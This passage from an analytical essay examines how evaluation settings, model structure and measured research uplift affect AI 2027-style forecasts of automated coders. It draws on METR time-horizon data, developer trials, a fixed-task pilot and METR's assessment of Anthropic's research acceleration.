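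Moss thinks the 80% horizons are wrong by much more, about a factor of ten, which would move the forecast by 12 to 15 months. Part of the difficulty is that an 80% horizon can mean two things. It can be the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on a task picked at random from all those of that length. The second standard is harder to meet because some tasks are unusually difficult, and it is closer to what a superhuman coder has to do. A forecaster who uses one definition for the starting horizon and the other for the required horizon could be wrong by a year even if the data are correct.

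Even a small correction can change the slope of the trend if it affects some models more than others. When METR fixed its curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20% and older ones by less. A 20% fall by itself sets the trend back by only a little over a month. But if the newest model's horizon falls by 20% and the horizon of a model from two years earlier stays the same, a doubling time of 4.3 months becomes about 4.6. Over ten more doublings, that adds two to three months.

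Drew Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They fitted a model without that assumption, in which difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and it predicted success better on tasks they had left out of the fit.

The formula therefore gives misleading results for horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. It converts that increase, nearly four doublings, into 14 to 18 months, even though an AI needs only a small improvement to make it. AI 2027's starting point of 15 minutes is in the middle of this range, so a modest error in measuring Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability could have put the model's horizon at 5 minutes or 25. The new method gives nearly the same results as the old one for the strongest models, whose horizons are well past this range.

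Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons follow a direct statistical estimate of each AI's ability almost perfectly. The upward trend in horizons is therefore good evidence that ability has grown steadily. Converting future ability into a horizon in hours is harder, because the longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours and nobody knows how difficulty rises for longer tasks.

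The argument about superexponential growth is largely about this unknown part of the curve. Suppose ability improves at a rate that doubles the horizon every four months. If difficulty rises half as fast with length for tasks longer than a week as for shorter ones, the horizon will double every two months once AIs can do week-long tasks. If it rises twice as fast, each doubling will take eight months. Better statistics on existing tasks can't show which is right.

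### Other errors in the forecast

Changes to the structure of AI 2027's model have moved its dates by as much as the largest corrections for evaluation settings. In May 2025, Lifland's median moved 18 months later under the time-horizon method, from August 2027 to February 2029, and 15 months later under the benchmarks-and-gaps method, from December 2028 to March 2030. The most likely year changed less, from 2026 to 2027 under the first method and from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028 under the second.

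The coding error in the speed-up calculation moved the forecast date by about nine months, roughly as much as a fivefold error in the horizon would. The switch to a new model in December 2025, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), pushed it back by three to five years. At four and a half months per doubling, the horizon would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 250 to delay the date by three years.

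A forecaster could therefore correct every setting and still miss by years because of the model's assumptions about growth and research speed. The settings matter most for milestones only a few doublings away, because different growth curves have little time to diverge.

### Corrections that overlap

Independent corrections to a horizon multiply, so under constant growth their months add up. Many of the corrections in these forecasts are not independent.

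Lifland's factor of 20, which gives an allowance of 19 months, already covers every difference between METR's tasks and real work. Adding 10 months for work that reviewers reject and six for Lifland's feedback gap would count some of those differences twice and bring the total to 35 months, nearly double the intended allowance. The comparison between benchmark results and success rates inside AI companies covers the same differences, so it can be used to check the factor of 20 but not added to it.

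The 8 to 10 month delay from moving to an 80% success rate is also easy to count twice, because a forecast that starts from an 80% horizon already includes it. In the other method, the feedback gap already includes part of the 4 to 8 month delay from removing best-of-k, so adding both in full would count that part twice.

The corrections for human times also overlap. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, METR's 30%, and part of Lifland's factor of 20 all reflect doubts about how long tasks take people.

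The longer time horizon that agents reach with AISI's larger token budget may bring the date of a capable agent forward by 10 to 13 months. But a superhuman coder also has to be cheap, and this budget allows 20 times as many tokens, so an agent that uses all of it costs up to 20 times as much to run. If costs fall tenfold a year, they take about 16 months to return to their original level, which could cancel the whole gain.

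Adding the effects of separate revisions doesn't reliably give the total change in a forecast. The separate effects Lifland reported for May 2025 add up to 21 months for the time-horizon method and 13 for benchmarks and gaps, but the medians moved by 18 and 15. Some of the difference is noise, since each figure came from 5,000 random runs, and some comes from interactions between the changes. The nine months for the coding error probably overlap with these revisions too, because both reduce the modeled speed-up from AI before it can do all the coding.

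## Forecasts checked against measured research speed-up

All the corrections so far start from AIs' scores on sets of tasks. Researchers can also measure whether people get more done when they use AI, and whether AI companies are improving their models faster than before. If the forecasts are roughly right, both effects should have been easy to see by late 2026.

### What uplift measures

Uplift is how much faster people work with AI than without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it more precisely. A company has an uplift of 4 if it would be equally happy with its AI tools or with no AI and employees who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

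An AI's score when working alone is a poor guide to how much it speeds up people's work. An agent may finish a task alone and still save little time if someone has to explain the task, check the result and rewrite it. According to METR's *Notes*, open-source maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written solutions that pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified. But an AI that never finishes a project alone can save its user hours every day.

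Uplift also depends on which tasks the researcher counts. METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. For example, a researcher might spend half of each day coding, both before and after getting an AI that makes coding eight times as fast. With the AI, she would write eight times as much code and do the same amount of everything else.

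| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | Yesterday's work now takes 1/2 + 1/16 of a day | 1.8 |
| Value | 8^0.5, if code and other work matter equally | 2.8 |
| New tasks | Today's work would have taken 4 + 1/2 days | 4.5 |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold figure to estimate uplift with the formula in the middle row. The estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 under a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work. It falls to around 2 if AI-written code is nearly twice as long as human code that does the same job and AI helps less with the most important code. His central estimate is 2.5.

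A third quantity, the pace of AI progress, usually rises less than uplift because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb in which research speeds up by the uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.5 would then make research about 1.7 times as fast.

### Trials with developers

METR's first uplift experiment ran from February to June 2025. According to 3Blue1Brown's *METR*, a profile of the organisation, 16 developers worked on 246 issues in mature open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each issue. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

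OpenAI's o3, released during the trial, had a time horizon of nearly two hours. But that figure is based on how long newcomers take to do the tasks, and the developers in the trial knew their code well.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced completion times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, which means they worked 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include a change of zero.

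These trials also have settings that could affect their results. The developers chose their own tasks, and METR cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

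When developers withhold tasks from a trial, it can miss much of the uplift. Suppose a developer withholds 30% of their work, measured by how long it takes without AI, and AI makes this work four times as fast. If AI cuts the time for the rest by 4%, the developer's true uplift is 1.34, but the trial measures 1.04. The bias grows as AI improves, because developers become less willing to work without it, so the trial hides more of what newer models can do, as a tight token budget does.

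METR therefore treats the later estimates as a likely lower bound and as very weak evidence about the size of any improvement since the first trial. Its *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models materially speed up developers.

### A fixed task

Giving everyone the same task solves the problem of withheld work. Bravansky and Mahamud piloted this design in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. Each worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

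This figure compares two AIs, so it isn't directly comparable to the results of the earlier trials, which compared AI with no AI. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI was making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast in early 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced its Mythos model. If Opus 4.6 provided that speed-up, and the pilot's result held for engineering in general, Fable 5 would make engineers about 2.9 times as fast as they would be without AI.

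The result probably doesn't hold that widely. The task had a clear numerical goal, like those in RE-Bench, which includes a very similar task. Only active human time counted towards the limit, so an agent could work alone for hours without using up the participant's allotted time. Returns also tend to diminish in optimisation work, where a slightly better final result can take several more hours to reach. These conditions favour the newer model, but the eight-hour limit may put it at a disadvantage, since newer models may help most on projects too long for the older one.

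Surveys cover a wider range of work but depend on people's impressions. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them three times as fast. In March, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that their output had increased 4 times, which Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt thought was very unlikely to be accurate. By November their informal estimates had reached about 12 times. The first trial is a good reason to discount such figures, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

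### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

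METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Researchers described "signs of life", but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

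#### The benchmarks behind the estimate

The main public evidence for the doubling is itself a set of benchmark scores. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

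When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which could make recent progress look slower than it was.

As with the time-horizon trend, a setting distorts this comparison only if it affects some models more than others. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and a larger token budget adds five points to the score of this year's best model but nothing to last year's. The index then rises by 20 points, and progress appears a third faster. The extra five points may be a real gain for a company that can afford the tokens, but they do not show that researchers are finding improvements faster.

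The period measured also matters, because a single large advance can double a year's progress without starting a lasting trend. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that this happened with Mythos, but that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule it out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Other evidence may support the estimate better than AECI does, but most of it is in the passages that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted material. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

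METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic. One team member declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate of just below 2 for the speed-up, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated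 research.

METR's estimate is credible enough to count as evidence of a real acceleration, since METR had unusual access and Anthropic had reached a similar figure. But it is too imprecise to distinguish a modest acceleration from a very large one, and it depends much more on benchmarks than the developer trials do.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its effect is a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The uplift this requires depends on how researchers' work contributes to overall progress.

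In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that labour must speed up by a factor much larger than 1.7 for overall progress to double. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress and not the growth of training compute, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and the supply of compute for experiments doesn't change, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the required labour speed-up at 4 to 9 times.

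The table compares a similar calculation with the simpler rule that Kwa cites. The middle column applies the exponent of 0.55 to overall progress. The last column assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms, as AI 2027's forecast does, and then squares the speed-up in algorithms.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Uplift by the simpler rule | Uplift if only algorithms speed up |
|---|---|---|
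| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 25 |

The last column fits METR's estimate better, because AECI scores also reflect training compute, and AI did not speed up its growth. Cotra raises the requirement further, to around 10, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner and each new one takes more work. This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure. The staff's figure comes from informal impressions, and Cotra's depends on several uncertain assumptions, each of which can double or halve the result.

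The simpler rule gives 2.6, close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from code output a few months earlier. Depending on the rule, the same measured pace can imply either a fairly ordinary uplift or a very large one.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

AI 2027's forecasters have gradually given this kind of evidence more weight. The table lists Kokotajlo's median forecasts, though the milestone being forecast changes partway through.

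| Update | Main change | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model of how AI speeds up research | Automated Coder in late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Shorter doubling time and lower required horizon | Automated Coder in mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Uplift and revenue added to the time horizon | Superhuman AI researcher around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

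Up to and including its April revision, the AI Futures Project used only the time horizon to set how capable an Automated Coder had to be. In August it added two other anchors, uplift and revenue. The forecasters extrapolate each one until it reaches a level they take to represent the milestone.

#### The uplift anchor

In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help at all. If uplift is U₀ today, the milestone requires U₁, and uplift minus one doubles every T months, the wait is

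t = T × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These imply 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and produce an Automated Coder in about May 2028. The next table keeps the required uplift at 20 and varies the other two inputs. Its lowest uplift is the second developer trial's result for new participants, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and its highest is Anthropic's survey figure from the spring.

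| Current uplift | Months if T is 3.6 | Months if T is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 32 | 44 |
| 1.7 | 17 | 24 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 |

The required uplift affects the forecast less than the required time horizon does. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the forecasters' full model, adds three or four months, whereas replacing Jurkovic's required horizon with Lifland's adds more than two years at AI 2027's median doubling time. The weak point of the uplift method is its starting value, which nobody has measured well.

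The doubling time of uplift minus one is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos was above the company's long-term trend on AECI, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. As a rough check, if uplift in the fixed-task pilot rose from 1.6 with Opus 4.6 to 2.9 with Fable 5, uplift minus one doubled about 1.6 times in less than nine months, so the doubling time was at most about five and a half months. But the pilot covers a kind of work on which AI is unusually strong.

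#### The revenue anchor

The revenue method uses what customers pay as a sign of what AI can do. Revenue is easy to count and reflects work that no benchmark includes. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue takes 17 months to increase tenfold if it grows fivefold a year, and 12 months if it grows tenfold a year.

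Revenue can also rise because a company gives customers a larger share of its computing power or changes its profit margins. Forecasters still have to guess how much the leading company will be earning when it has an Automated Coder, which is no easier to observe in advance than the required horizon.

Both anchors still depend partly on benchmarks. The forecasters used AECI to adjust the growth of uplift, and they related revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index before projecting it forward. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement justifies only a little more confidence, because the methods share a model of future progress and he chose the inputs to each. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge they may have unconsciously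 leaned towards their existing views.

#### Comparing events with the scenario

The forecasters also compared events with AI 2027's predictions. By August they had raised their estimate of measurable progress from 65% of the scenario's pace to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Research uplift was one of the indicators furthest behind schedule, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario began.

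Three months later they thought uplift was ahead of schedule. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months later in AI 2027. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo moved his median for it forward by at least a year.

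This is a large revision to base on such an uncertain measurement. At the low end of METR's range, progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI still accounts for 80% of that acceleration, AI alone makes progress about 1.23 times as fast. AI 2027 has algorithms improving 50% faster by early 2026, which makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast if algorithms account for half of it. Actual progress would therefore be more than half a year behind the scenario instead of five months ahead.

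The forecast date also depends on how the forecasters convert pace into uplift. If AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, and coding uplift equals the uplift for research labour as a whole, the uplift could be 5.8 or, by the simpler rule, 2.6. With Kokotajlo's August values for the other inputs, an uplift of 5.8 puts the Automated Coder in about September 2027. An uplift of 2.6 puts it in about May 2028, the same month his August inputs gave, so by the simpler rule METR's finding was roughly what he should have expected. Coding uplift is probably higher than uplift for research as a whole, so both dates may be somewhat late.

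### Agreement on pace, and errors that cancel

The evidence on research speed suggests that benchmark progress has had more than a small effect on AI development. Greenblatt, one of the better-informed outside forecasters, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate of the speed-up is well above that range, and is more consistent with AI 2027's original median forecasts of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder than with FutureSearch's median of 2032.

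But a forecaster can get the date right with the wrong inputs. Suppose a generous scorer makes today's time horizon look eight times as long as it is on real work, so the forecaster leaves out three doublings. Suppose a tight token budget also hides some of the recent improvement, so the measured doubling time is 4.5 months when the true one is 3.6. The table compares the predicted and actual number of months to milestones at different distances.

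| Doublings the forecaster counts | Predicted months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 25 |
| 12 | 54 | 54 |
| 20 | 90 | 83 |

The nearest milestone would arrive seven months late and the most distant one seven months early, but anyone who checked only the middle milestone would conclude that both measurements were correct.

AI 2027's time-horizon forecast may contain errors of this kind. Its median doubling time was four and a half months, longer than the 3.6 months Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026, which made the forecast too late. Its starting horizon came from automatically scored tasks, but agents have much shorter horizons on AI companies' own work. Jurkovic's low horizon requirement barely allowed for this gap, which made his forecast too early. Lifland's much longer requirement did allow for it, so the same measured pace could be consistent with his dates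 for different reasons.

Research speed is also a weak measure of how far AI is from automating research. A company can work much faster with agents that need constant supervision, so a speed-up of 1.7 is compatible with a feedback gap of either 3 or 18 months. METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own is more informative. Public models already had time horizons of up to 27 hours, so this finding supports a substantial allowance for the difference between benchmark tasks and research. It doesn't show how much of that difference comes from any one evaluation setting.

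METR could use the fixed-task design to isolate the effect of a scorer, a program that measures the script's speed. Some participants would have the scorer and others would judge their changes without it, and each group would use both AI models. If Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.6 were much smaller without the scorer, forecasters would have reason to discount recent gains on scored tasks when they predict progress on unscored tasks.
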